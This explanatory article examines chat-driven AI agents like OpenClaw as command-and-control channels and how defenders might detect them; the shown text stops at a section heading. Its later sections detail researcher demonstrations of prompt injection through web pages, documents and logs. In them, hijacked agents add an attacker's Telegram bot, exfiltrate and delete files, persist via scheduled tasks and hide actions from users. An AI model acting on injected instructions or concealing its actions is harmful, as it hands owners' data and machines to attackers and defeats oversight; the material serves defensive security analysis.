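# Messaging applications as command-and-control channels for AI agents, and the problem of detecting them

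## The basics of chat-driven agents, command channels and encryption

A chat-driven agent is an AI program that takes instructions through a messaging application such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack or Discord and carries them out on another computer. For example, a person on a train can use Telegram to ask for the total of last month's invoices. An agent on their laptop at home receives the message, opens the right folder, adds up the figures and replies in the same conversation, with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers this for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users send requests through Telegram, Discord or iMessage, and the agent works on their own machine with their own files. Anthropic's Dispatch feature does much the same through Claude's phone app, and a writer for Fortune (2026) used it to find a lost file on a desktop computer.

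Whoever controls the conversation controls the agent, which can typically access whatever its user can on the same computer. To anyone watching the network, the exchange looks much like two people chatting. Computer security has dealt for decades with programs controlled remotely through ordinary-looking connections, mostly in break-ins, and its terms also apply to AI agents with some adjustments.

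### What makes a program an agent

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how to find unapproved agents on company computers. It defines an agent by three parts: a connection to a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine; a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and tools that act on the agent's surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser.

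The loop and the tools separate an agent from a chatbot. Canale and Soulis describe the difference as acting rather than answering. In the invoice example, the model receives the request and produces text that the surrounding program treats as an action, such as listing the files in the folder. The program executes the action and feeds the list back to the model, which then produces the next action, and so on until it produces an answer for the user. A chatbot using the same model could explain how to total invoices, or add up figures that the user pasted in, but it could not open the folder.

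This definition of an agent depends on what the software does, so it covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines. Checking a list of installed products can therefore miss agents, since a short script has no installer. The definition also does not specify how instructions arrive. Many agents take them from a person typing at the same computer. A chat-driven agent adds a gateway, the program on the agent's computer that connects one or more chat accounts to the model and its tools.

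### Command-and-control

In an intrusion, command-and-control, or C2, is the connection that carries instructions to a program and returns the results. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods, defines it as the set of techniques that adversaries may use to communicate with systems under their control within a victim's network. Plenty of legitimate software also has a command channel, but MITRE's definition covers only those used by adversaries.

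MITRE also develops CALDERA, a tool that simulates intrusions so that defenders can practise against them. CALDERA's *Learning the terminology* defines an "agent" as a program on the target computer that connects to a server at intervals, collects instructions, runs them and sends back the results. Security people used the word in this sense before language models existed, and such a program doesn't need a model. It usually starts the connection itself because firewalls and home routers tend to block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

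An intruder normally needs a fourth function, persistence, which lets the program survive a restart of the computer. MITRE treats persistence separately from command-and-control, but the two belong together in practice because a channel is of little use if the program disappears at the next reboot.

A chat-driven agent can perform all four functions for its owner, openly and by design. *Messaging Gateway*, Nous Research's manual for the Hermes agent's gateway, describes a single background process that connects to about twenty services, including Telegram, Signal and e-mail.

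- **Delivering tasks.** The owner's chat messages are the tasks, and a further message sent while the agent is working redirects it.
- **Returning results.** A long job can run in the background, and its result arrives in the chat where the owner asked for it. If the gateway crashes before the platform confirms receipt of an answer, the gateway sends the stored answer again after it restarts, with at most three attempts and a limit of 24 hours.
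- **Surviving restarts.** On a Linux server the owner can install the gateway as a system service, which starts again at boot without anyone logging in.

Checking in can mean either polling a server for orders or waking on an internal timer. Anthropic's Telegram plugin polls Telegram for new messages, which is CALDERA's pattern with a chat company's server in the middle. Hermes also has an internal scheduler that checks every 60 seconds for jobs that are due and runs them. *Heartbeat*, a manual page for OpenClaw, a similar self-hosted gateway, describes a timer that wakes the agent every 30 or 60 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention. These timers do not fetch orders, but they let an agent act and contact its model when nobody has written to it for hours. Analysts often treat contact at regular intervals as a sign of an intruder's program, but an agent running a scheduled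 task, such as a calendar reminder, can produce the same pattern.

Not every product performs all four functions by default. Messages reach Claude Code only while a session is open, so a user who wants it always available has to keep a session running in the background.

MITRE's catalogue has an entry that fits the chat case. Intruders may relay commands through an existing, legitimate web service and, in the two-way version, receive the output over the same service. According to MITRE, intruders favor such services because computers on the network were probably contacting them before the break-in, and because they commonly encrypt their traffic. Another entry covers remote-support software, which technicians use every day and which becomes a command-and-control channel when an adversary uses it. A chat-driven agent can likewise serve its owner or an intruder. The four functions describe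 both cases equally well, so a defender who detects all four knows that a command channel exists but not whose it is.

### Two meanings of "covert channel"

Security writers often call such connections covert channels. For example, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks writes in its explainer *What is a Command and Control Attack?* that command-and-control "usually involves one or more covert channels". Used this loosely, the term means any communication hidden from those who should see it. The original meaning is narrower, and the difference affects what a defender should look for.

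The term comes from Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Even if the system prevents the service from reading anything the customer has not granted, the service can still send its author the data it was given, and the customer will generally see no sign of the leak. Lampson defined the confinement problem as the problem of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

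Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service must produce anyway, such as the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, and the service can hide a few bits of data in the amounts. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". A service might alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while a second program on the same machine measures the slowdowns and reads them as ones and zeros. Such a channel is slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code could get the message through with any nonzero effect, however small.

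Telegram is built to carry messages, so using it to instruct an agent does not make it a covert channel in this sense. The sender can write the instruction in the message itself instead of encoding it in a side effect. The closest case on Lampson's list is a service that uses the system's own message facility to send a message to a process its owner controls, and he classed that case under storage. The loose sense of "covert channel" therefore fits this subject, though "misuse of a channel built to carry messages" describes it better. The quantity of ordinary chat around the instruction hides it.

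Detecting a covert channel in the strict sense requires nearly the opposite work from detecting commands sent over chat. A covert channel is hard to find. Lampson proposed enumerating every path and blocking each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking was impractical, he suggested limiting how much data the channel could carry. With chat, the defender already knows about the channel and can find the connection in a firewall log. Limiting its capacity achieves little, because a damaging instruction may be only ten words long.

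Lampson's masking rule, which covers legitimate and covert channels, is also hard to apply to chat-driven agents. It requires the caller to determine everything the program puts into the channel, but an owner who could write the agent's replies in advance would not need to ask for them. The closest practical equivalent is for the owner to approve each outgoing message by hand, which removes most of the convenience. The remaining questions are which program opened the connection, which account is at the other end, and who controls that account.

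An agent could also use a covert channel in the strict sense, for example by leaking data through the timing of its replies instead of their wording. A defender who checks accounts and programs would not notice this channel.

### What encryption hides

Chat services encrypt their traffic, and the kind of encryption determines who can read an instruction. TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects the connection between a computer and a server. Its purpose is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery, according to the current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026). The protection ends at the server, which decrypts what it receives. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in the conversation hold the keys, so the chat company passes along text it cannot read.

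Neither kind hides everything. Metadata is what encryption leaves visible, such as the addresses at each end, the size and direction of each packet of data, and the times. For the invoice request, the division looks like this:

| Observer | With TLS only | With end-to-end encryption as well |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the home or office network | Addresses, packet sizes, directions and times | The same |
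| Chat company | The text, the accounts and the times | The accounts and the times |
| The agent's own computer | Everything | Everything |
| Provider of a remote model | Whatever the gateway forwards | The same |

The last row has no equivalent in a conversation between two people. The gateway is one of the devices in the chat, so it decrypts the request. If the model runs elsewhere, the gateway then sends the content to the model's provider over a separate TLS connection. End-to-end encryption stops the chat company from reading the messages, but an owner who chose Signal for privacy may still be sharing the invoices with an AI company.

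The opening message of a TLS connection has traditionally carried the server's name in readable form, so a network operator could see that a laptop was contacting a particular chat service. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) standardised a way to encrypt that message. Where both sides support it, the operator can no longer read the name but can still see the IP address and the size and timing of the traffic. The address may do little to identify the service, because many unrelated services share the same delivery networks. Canale and Soulis add that an operator watching the network cannot see which program on the laptop opened the connection, or detect a model that runs locally.

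### Who gives the orders

An owner's agent and an intruder's can look alike in what they do and in the traffic they produce, so telling them apart depends largely on who is giving the orders. There are four possibilities for who that is.

The authorised owner set up the agent and has permission to use the computer and the data on it. Owners can admit other people too, usually through an allowlist, a list of accounts whose messages the gateway accepts. Hermes refuses everyone else by default. Adding someone to the allowlist can give them some control over the computer through the agent. Hermes lets the owner separate administrators from regular users, but this currently restricts only slash commands, the typed shortcuts that control the program, so regular users can still ask the agent for things in plain words. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through its own channels can approve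 or deny the agent's use of tools.

An insider who breaks policy owns the agent but lacks the employer's permission to run it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. The survey covered AI of every kind, so it is evidence that the behaviour is common but does not measure how many chat-driven agents are running. Technical checks on the sender do not help, because the orders come from the account the agent expects. Anthropic blocks channels on its Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables them, but users with a personal subscription and no organisation skip that check.

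An outsider without permission might take over an account on the allowlist, exploit a flaw in the gateway, or use prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a message, page or file as an instruction. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, attributes part of the exposure to the design choice of sending instructions through channels made for people to talk to each other, not for controlling machines. The gateway checks an identifier against a list and does not telephone to confirm a strange request, as a colleague might.

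*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 35 security advisories, spread over 15 chat platforms, for the part of one gateway that connects to those platforms. In 13 of them, the allowlist relied on a sender identity that could change on the platform. Another 10 involved a failure to verify that an incoming request came from the platform, and the remaining 12 involved leaked credentials or injected content. Advisories record reported flaws, so the count doesn't measure how many break-ins took place.

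Other agents can give orders too. Canale and Soulis observe that agents leave behind scripts and automations, some of which are themselves agents. An agent can also post in a group chat that a second agent reads. The instruction may originate in the owner's actual request, a misreading of that request, or text that an outsider planted several steps earlier. The second agent's log would show a message from a permitted account, so an investigator would need the first agent's log to establish whether a person had asked for anything of the kind.

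## How a chat message becomes an action on a computer

OpenClaw, a free and open-source self-hosted gateway, is a good example because its manual covers almost every step between a message and an action.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. Within ten weeks he had renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By early March the program had about 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, though stars measure interest rather than installations. That month Chinese authorities restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks over security concerns. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with simpler installation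 and sessions that several people can share.

### The gateway

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one long-running process, the gateway, that holds all of the chat connections. The owner's other controls, such as a web page and a command-line program, connect to the gateway and not to the chat services. Companion devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes, also connect to it. A node such as a phone or a second computer can let the agent use its camera, get its location or record its screen, so an instruction that reaches one computer may cause an action on another device.

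These control connections use port 18789. By default, the gateway listens there only on the loopback address, which other computers can't reach. If the owner opens the gateway to a wider network, a new device needs the owner's approval before the gateway issues it a token. The gateway can automatically approve programs on its own computer.

### One request, from the phone to the file and back

Suppose the owner has set up a Telegram bot and sends it the message "summarise the report in my documents folder". The phone sends the text to Telegram's server over an encrypted connection, using the owner's Telegram login. The server can read the text, and holds it with the sender's numeric user ID for the bot to collect.

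The gateway collects the message with a different credential, the bot token. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram*, the owner gets this secret string from BotFather, Telegram's bot for creating bots, and pastes it into OpenClaw. The gateway uses long polling by default. It sends Telegram the token with a request for new messages, and the server holds the request open until something arrives or a time limit passes. Any new messages come back in a batch with their senders' IDs.

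According to OpenClaw's *Telegram transports*, the gateway saves each batch in a database on disk before it continues polling. A crash is therefore unlikely to lose a request, but it can cause the agent to carry one out twice. For example, if the gateway fails after the agent has sent an e-mail but before marking the job as finished, the agent may send the e-mail again. An investigator who finds two identical actions may therefore be seeing the result of a single instruction.

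Next the gateway compares the sender's ID with its list of permitted senders. This check needs no further secret, because the gateway relies on the ID that Telegram supplied. If the sender passes, the gateway sends the request to the model along with earlier messages, the agent's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It authenticates to the model's provider with an API key or a subscription login. The model returns a text request for a tool, in this case one that lists the documents folder. OpenClaw also works with models that run locally, in which case the request stays on the computer.

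The tool takes the folder's location and returns the names of the files in it. The operating system allows this because the gateway runs under a user account that has permission to read the folder. This step uses neither the bot token nor the model key. In the main conversation, OpenClaw runs its tools directly on the computer unless the owner configures a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access.

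The gateway sends the file names to the model, which makes a second tool call to read the report. The gateway then passes the report's text to the model, which writes the summary. One chat message has led to three calls to the model, and the last sent the whole report to a remote model provider. Telegram handles only the one-sentence message and the summary.

The gateway then sends the summary to Telegram, again with the bot token, and Telegram delivers it to the phone. Other services differ slightly. On WhatsApp, according to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp*, the gateway sends a typing indicator while the agent works and by default splits answers longer than 4,000 characters. The gateway counts a reply as sent only after its WhatsApp library returns a message ID, so the agent's transcript can contain an answer that never reached the owner.

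The agent's computer holds all the credentials in this example except the owner's login, which is on the phone. Version 2.0, as released in August, did not encrypt the passwords and keys in its secret store on disk, so a program that could read the store's files could copy those credentials.

### Why the computer needs no open port

OpenClaw can receive chat messages without opening a port to incoming connections from other machines. Its gateway starts the connection to Telegram and receives messages over it, just as a browser receives a web page over a connection it started. At the firewall, the computer therefore looks like any other client of a chat service.

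Slack achieves the same result differently. A Slack application can receive messages at a public web address, but something has to listen there. *Socket Mode* removes that requirement. According to Slack's *Using Socket Mode*, the application presents a token and receives the address of a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data in both directions. Slack recommends this mode for OpenClaw because it needs no public address. WhatsApp and Discord connections also use a socket that the agent's side opens.

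OpenClaw connects to Signal differently, through signal-cli, a separate program that normally runs on the same machine and holds the connection to Signal's servers. A defender who traces Signal traffic to a process on that computer will find signal-cli and will still have to link it to an agent.

Owners can choose inbound connections on Telegram and Slack. Telegram then sends each message to a public address through a webhook, a web request that one service makes to another when something happens. Slack suggests the equivalent for people who run several copies of the same application. Both require a server that accepts connections from the internet, which makes the installation easier to find from outside.

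The owner can message the gateway from anywhere with just the Telegram app, whereas using the gateway's own control page remotely requires a private network or an encrypted tunnel into the computer. An administrator who closes every inbound port will block direct access to the control page but not the chat channel.

### Bot accounts and linked devices

The two main ways for an agent to appear in a chat service are as a bot account and as a linked device. A bot account belongs to the software, and the platform registers it as automated. A linked device is an additional client on a person's account, like WhatsApp in a desktop browser. The choice determines what the other party sees, how much of the owner's correspondence reaches the agent's computer, and whether the platform can read the instructions sent to the agent.

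| Service | How OpenClaw connects | Secret on the agent's computer | What the other party sees | Can the platform read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Bot account | Bot token | A bot | Yes |
| Slack | Bot account | Bot token, plus an app-level token in Socket Mode | An app | Yes |
| Discord | Bot account | Bot token | An app | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Linked device | Session credentials from scanning a QR code | The person whose number it is | No |
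| Signal | Linked device, or an ordinary account with its own number | Account keys | The person, or an ordinary contact | No |

With a bot account, the platform passes readable text to whichever program presents the bot's token. The token works from any computer, so a person who copies it can impersonate the agent without access to the owner's account. On WhatsApp and Signal, the agent's computer holds its own keys, so end-to-end encryption still protects messages until they reach the gateway.

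A linked device also receives far more than instructions for the agent. *Groups*, a page from the OpenClaw-derived project OpenSkyNet, points out that WhatsApp has no separate bot user and that the agent can see any group its owner belongs to. The gateway can discard messages from groups that are not on its list, but only after they have reached the computer. By contrast, a Telegram bot does not receive ordinary group messages unless its owner turns off the platform's privacy mode or makes the bot an administrator, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*.

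When the owner and the agent share an account, the gateway has to distinguish the owner's instructions from the agent's replies. On Signal, OpenClaw ignores messages from the account it is linked to, which prevents the agent from answering itself in a loop. It therefore recommends a separate number for the agent. That number is an ordinary Signal account, with no label showing that software operates it. With Hermes, an owner can instead link their personal number and give instructions through Signal's "Note to Self" conversation, according to Nous Research.

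On WhatsApp, OpenClaw accepts messages that owners send to themselves, even if their number is not on the list of permitted senders. Owners can prevent this by turning the feature off or disabling private messages. Many people use their chat with themselves as a notepad, so after they link an agent, a reminder such as "cancel the Thursday booking" may reach the agent as a request.

### Whose messages the gateway accepts

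By default, private messages require pairing, in which an unknown sender receives a code and the gateway ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. On WhatsApp, a pairing request expires after an hour, and each account can have at most three pending. The owner can instead set a fixed allowlist, block all private messages, or accept them from anyone. OpenClaw warns that the last option lets any Telegram user who finds or guesses the bot's name command it, and advises using it only for public bots with tightly restricted tools.

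Telegram allowlists use numeric user IDs. People can change their usernames but not these numbers, so a stranger cannot gain access by taking a username that an approved person has given up. This addresses a weakness behind many of the security advisories on OpenClaw's chat connections. Some older installations still list usernames, which OpenClaw's repair tool tries to convert to IDs.

According to OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI*, when a sender's code is approved on the command line, the gateway also makes that sender the command owner if there isn't one yet. The command owner can change the configuration and approve dangerous actions. Later approvals only let a sender talk to the agent. An administrator who tests a new installation by approving a colleague first would therefore make the colleague the command owner, probably without meaning to. The web control page is safer because it makes this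 promotion a separate checkbox.

Approval in a private chat does not carry over to group chats. For a group message, the gateway checks whether it may respond in that group, then whether it may respond to the sender, and finally whether the message mentions the agent. On Telegram, OpenClaw blocks all groups by default until the owner lists some. On WhatsApp, every group is eligible if there is no list, although the gateway still checks the sender. Replying to one of the agent's messages on WhatsApp counts as a mention, but the sender must still be on the list of allowed senders.

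All these rules control who can make the agent start work, but not whose messages reach the model. OpenClaw handles the two separately and by default passes quoted messages, thread history and forwarded material to the model unaltered. On WhatsApp, up to 50 earlier group messages can accompany the request that triggers the agent. If an approved colleague asks for a summary of the discussion, the model also receives what unapproved members wrote.

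OpenClaw offers a stricter setting that filters this material by sender. Under its security policy, a report that the model can see an outsider's text counts as a bypass of access control only if the reporter also shows that a security boundary failed. Otherwise, it counts as a suggestion for hardening. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but an outsider's text can carry prompt injection, so a permitted-sender list protects less than its name suggests.

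### What stored conversations and wake-ups add

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the gateway stores the conversation and resends the relevant parts each time. By default, OpenClaw puts private messages from every chat service into one main conversation, so owners can start a task on Telegram and continue it on WhatsApp. However, if several people are allowed to message the agent, the model receives one person's messages as context when it answers another.

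OpenClaw recommends separate conversations in that case, to keep the messages apart. Both people still direct an agent on the same computer, though, and either can ask it to open the same file. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for users who do not trust each other.

Scheduled wake-ups use this stored material. The regular check is currently a job named "Proactive check", which OpenClaw runs in the agent's main conversation once the agent is idle. Any report goes to the owner as a private message. The job can work from a checklist, and a run is skipped if the owner has left the checklist explicitly empty. Owners can change or delete the job, and restarting the gateway does not restore it if it has been deleted.

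Because an agent can act on stored text when a timer fires, an action can come days after the instruction that caused it. A line that someone adds to the checklist on Monday may lead to an action on Friday, when nobody has written to the agent all day. An investigator who reads only the chat messages from just before the action would miss the cause. If a job comes due several times while a laptop is asleep, OpenClaw runs it once after the laptop wakes, so the activity is also less regular than the schedule.

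Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes two ways to repeat an instruction in Hermes. The instruction can run inside the existing conversation, where the model has access to everything said so far, or as a scheduled job that starts a fresh session each time, without that history. In the first case, it enters the conversation as a normal user message, so a transcript may show a request from the user at three in the morning that a timer sent while the user was asleep.

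### Where other products differ

OpenClaw leaves isolation to the owner, while NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs agents in containers by design. Containers are compartments of the operating system with their own restricted view of files and programs. The request to summarise a report would then succeed only if the owner had made that folder available inside the container. The chat message and the sender check could stay the same, but a misused agent would have access to less.

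NemoClaw, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and forwards messages between it and Telegram. It differs from a standard OpenClaw installation mainly in how the owner approves risky actions. In a standard installation, the owner can approve a command on WhatsApp or Signal with a thumbs-up reaction, so the request and the approval may pass through the same chat account. In NemoClaw, the owner approves or denies blocked network connections in a separate terminal program, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Tool for Monitoring and Controlling a Sandboxed AI* (2026). A person who controlled only the Telegram account could still give the agent tasks but could not approve a new outside connection. This arrangement is less convenient for the owner, who may have to return to a terminal before the agent can continue a task sent from a phone.

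Dispatch, part of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, needs no outside chat service, so Anthropic both carries the instruction and provides the model. There is no bot token to copy, and an employer can restrict the feature without blocking Telegram or Slack. But one company can see both the conversation and the file contents that the model receives.

### What each party can see

The table traces the request to summarise the report when the gateway uses a remote model. "Network operator" means whoever runs the network that the agent's computer uses, and "endpoint" means that computer. The phone is on a different network. With a local model, the model provider sees nothing, and the network operator sees no traffic to that provider.

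| Step | Network operator | Chat platform | Model provider | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone sends the request | Nothing | Accounts and time, plus the text if the agent uses a bot account | Nothing | Nothing yet |
| The gateway receives it | A connection to the chat service, with sizes and times | Which bot or linked device received it, and when | Nothing | The text, the sender's ID and the chat credential |
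| The gateway checks the sender | Nothing | Nothing, unless the gateway replies with a pairing code | Nothing | The rule and the result |
| The gateway calls the model | A connection to the provider, with sizes and times | Possibly a typing indicator | The request, earlier conversation and tool descriptions | Everything sent and returned |
| A tool lists the folder and reads the report | Nothing, if the files are stored locally | Nothing | Nothing until the gateway sends the results | The process, the folder and the file |
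| The gateway sends the results to the model | More traffic to the provider, including a larger upload for a long report | Possibly a typing indicator | The file names, the report's text and the summary | Everything sent and returned |
| The gateway replies | Traffic to the chat service | Accounts and time, plus the summary if the agent uses a bot account | Nothing further | The summary and whether the platform accepted it |

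## How someone other than the owner comes to give the orders

A list of permitted senders controls who can start a chat-driven agent by messaging it. Outsiders can get around the list by planting instructions in something the agent reads, changing its memory, offering it a malicious add-on, or reaching the gateway's control interface directly. An employee who breaks company policy needs none of these methods, because the employee set up the agent and is already on the list. Each case abuses a different kind of trust, and a measure that protects one often doesn't protect the others.

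### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) examined four OpenClaw cases for ATLAS, its catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Researchers carried out all four, so the cases show what was possible, not actual crimes.

| Case | How the researchers got in | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces that anyone on the internet could reach | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
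| 26 January | A skill, or add-on, with a malicious instruction hidden in it | The ability to run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | A changed configuration, an escape from the sandbox and commands on the computer itself |
| 3 February | A web page containing instructions for the model | Lasting instructions that made the agent take new commands from a remote server |

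MITRE counted seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table has 14 techniques and does not mark the seven, and some of the 14 are older than OpenClaw. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) included poisoning an agent's memory and modifying its configuration by October 2025, a month before OpenClaw's first release. The security company Trend Micro adds that prompt injection threatens any agent that uses a language model to reason. The table is more useful as a list of the weaknesses in OpenClaw that made known techniques effective. For example, skills ran with all the agent's privileges, and a single agent both read outside material and took high-privilege actions.

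ATLAS grades techniques by the evidence for them. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A "demonstrated" technique has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. A "realized" technique has been used by a threat actor in a real incident. In the OpenClaw table, MITRE rates supply-chain compromise and the theft of data through an agent's tools as realized, and everything else as demonstrated. The grades cover use of a technique anywhere, so "realized" does not mean that a threat actor has used it against an OpenClaw user.

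Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a filter that now lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades. They also report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a grade from February may be out of date.

### Text that the model takes for an instruction

Prompt injection works because a model receives the owner's request and the material for the task as one body of text. If the owner asks for a summary of a document, a sentence in the document that reads like an order may change what the model does next. According to Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, OpenClaw had no hard separation between the owner's request and the material. Injected text can come from e-mails, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages or other people's messages in a channel, and its author doesn't need permission to command the agent.

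An attacker can also inject instructions through the agent's own logs. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders write text into the log of a gateway exposed to the internet, which the agent reads when troubleshooting. Eye Security, which analysed the flaw, expected an attacker to influence the agent's reasoning and perhaps obtain some data, but not to take over the agent instantly. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in mid-February.

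One of the two main defences MITRE proposes is guardrails, which are filters that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In February, OpenClaw had a simpler, related measure, a set of markers that labelled outside text for the model. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at the security company HiddenLayer found that the markers covered only certain sources, and got an injection past them in a test. They recommend adding a trained classifier to such markers and routing all traffic to the model through one point where the classifier can check it. They also warn that when a second language model acts as the judge, an attacker can often inject instructions into it too.

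MITRE's other proposal is to restrict the agent's tools once untrusted material has entered the conversation. This doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page could still write a summary but could not run a command or send a file. However, many ordinary requests require the agent to read outside material and then act on it, so a request such as "Read the supplier's e-mail and update the price list" would stop halfway. MITRE gives no figures for how many attacks either measure prevents or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt.

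Human approval is the remaining check on a misled model. In their test, McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw ran tools without asking the user, even the first time it used a given tool. They want explicit approval before each call. They also want narrow, purpose-built tools in place of a general command line, partly because an owner can judge a request to read one named file more easily than a line of shell code. But an agent with only narrow tools can do only what someone has built a tool for, and requiring approval takes away some of the benefit of an agent that works while its owner is away. An owner who gets many harmless requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

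OpenClaw now accepts a thumbs-up in chat as approval. This helps against a misleading document but does little against someone who controls the owner's chat account.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

An injected instruction can do more damage if the agent remembers it after the conversation ends. OpenClaw kept long-term memory and standing instructions in files that the agent could edit. According to MITRE, the memory stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry. Weeks after reading a stranger's website, the agent could therefore mistake a line from it for something the owner had said.

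HiddenLayer and Zenity each used this weakness to turn a single injection into lasting control. Both demonstrations began with text that the agent read during a normal task, but they differed in how the later commands arrived.

In HiddenLayer's demonstration, McCauley and colleagues had a user ask an OpenClaw agent to summarise a malicious web page. The page's text led the model to download and run a script, which added lines to a file of standing instructions. OpenClaw loaded that file into every new session and, by default, had the agent work through it every 30 minutes. The added lines were instructions to check the researchers' web server for tasks and carry them out. In one of those tasks, the agent sent the researchers the user's stored keys, including the tokens for messaging apps.

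All the later commands in this demonstration came from an ordinary web server, as MITRE also reports. The researchers used a web page for the original injection for simplicity, but noted that a WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord message could have delivered it. A defender who watched only the agent's chats would have seen a request for a summary and nothing afterwards.

Zenity Labs built a scenario in which an employee had connected an agent to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. The agent processed a document with normal business text at the top and a prompt injection further down. The injection caused the agent to add a second chat connection, to a Telegram bot the researchers had already created, with their own account as a permitted sender. The researchers then received a Telegram message confirming that the connection worked.

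Over Telegram, the researchers had the agent list the files on the desktop, send the contents of some files to a server they controlled, and delete the originals. Slack was no longer involved, so the company's controls there had nothing to detect. The sender check worked as intended and accepted the attacker's account because the agent had put that account on the list.

The researchers then used the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows. Every two minutes, the task rewrote the file that defines the agent's identity, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from an outside server. Finally, they had the agent install Sliver, a standard C2 implant for remote control, after which they no longer needed the agent. A defender who found and deleted the unfamiliar Telegram bot would have left the other two channels, the outside server and Sliver, in place.

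The proposed defences aim to keep the agent from rewriting itself. McCauley and colleagues would put the files that shape its behaviour behind a barrier it cannot bypass, and have the user approve any change to its skills, tools or standing instructions. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, lists similar measures, including explicit approval for every new chat connection. This requirement would have interrupted Zenity's attack at its first step, and it adds little work for users because they rarely add a chat service. Locking the agent's memory is more inconvenient, since the agent can then no longer save its owner's preferences, such as a preference for morning meetings.

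MITRE adds "memory hardening" and separating the part of the system that reads outside material from the part that can act on the computer. The reading part still has to pass something to the acting part, and a summary can carry a bad instruction just as a web page can. These sources contain no measurements of how well any of these measures works. MITRE's table lists no mitigation for modifying an agent's configuration, the step that gave Zenity its Telegram connection, only the note "Still Under Investigation".

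### The ATLAS technique "AI Agent"

Both demonstrations reached a situation that ATLAS lists in its command-and-control group as "AI Agent" (AML.T0108). MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent* defines it as the abuse of AI agents already present on a victim's system for command and control. The intruder does not have to install a remote-control program, because the owner has already installed an agent that can run commands and reach the internet.

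The adversary first uses prompt injection to change the agent's behaviour, then relies on the agent's tools to retrieve and execute commands. Changes to the agent's configuration or memory keep the adversary in control. The adversary may also instruct the agent not to report its actions to the user, so the owner cannot rely on the agent's account of what it has been doing.

MITRE D3FEND's *AI Service API* describes a neighbouring entry, AML.T0096, in which the adversary hides commands in the normal traffic of an AI service that the victim's system uses. The program that carries out those commands can be ordinary malware, whereas in AML.T0108 the agent carries them out, and they can arrive by any route. Neither definition requires a chat application.

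PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, grades AML.T0108 as "demonstrated" and links no mitigation to the technique as a whole. The defences described above apply to its individual steps.

### How much of the evidence concerns chat

There is little direct evidence that an outsider can command an AI agent through chat, and it comes mainly from the first stage of Zenity's demonstration. Zenity showed that the attack was possible in early 2026, but it withheld the injection text and gave no success rate over repeated attempts, so the attack's reliability is largely unknown. In early February, Underhill reported no indication that anyone was exploiting the behaviour in the wild.

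In *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, Flare says it confirmed malicious activity against OpenClaw users, including the theft of API keys, the interception of messages on several platforms, and information-stealing malware shared through Telegram. If this is right, criminals were attacking these installations soon after they became popular. But an attacker can intercept messages or distribute malware on Telegram without giving an agent orders through a chat account.

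In MITRE's case of 25 January, the researcher prompted the agent "via the chat interface". This was most likely the chat box on the gateway's own control page, not Telegram or WhatsApp, because the case concerned exposed control interfaces. Ordinary malware does take commands over Telegram, which shows that Telegram can carry such commands but is not evidence about agents.

An outsider who has gained control of an agent has no strong need for chat, because a web server also works. In Zenity's demonstration, the server connection was more durable than the chat connection. Still, the agent already supports chat, and the attacker's chat traffic looks much like the owner's. A defender should therefore check for unfamiliar chat connections without assuming that the attacker used one.

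### Skills written by strangers

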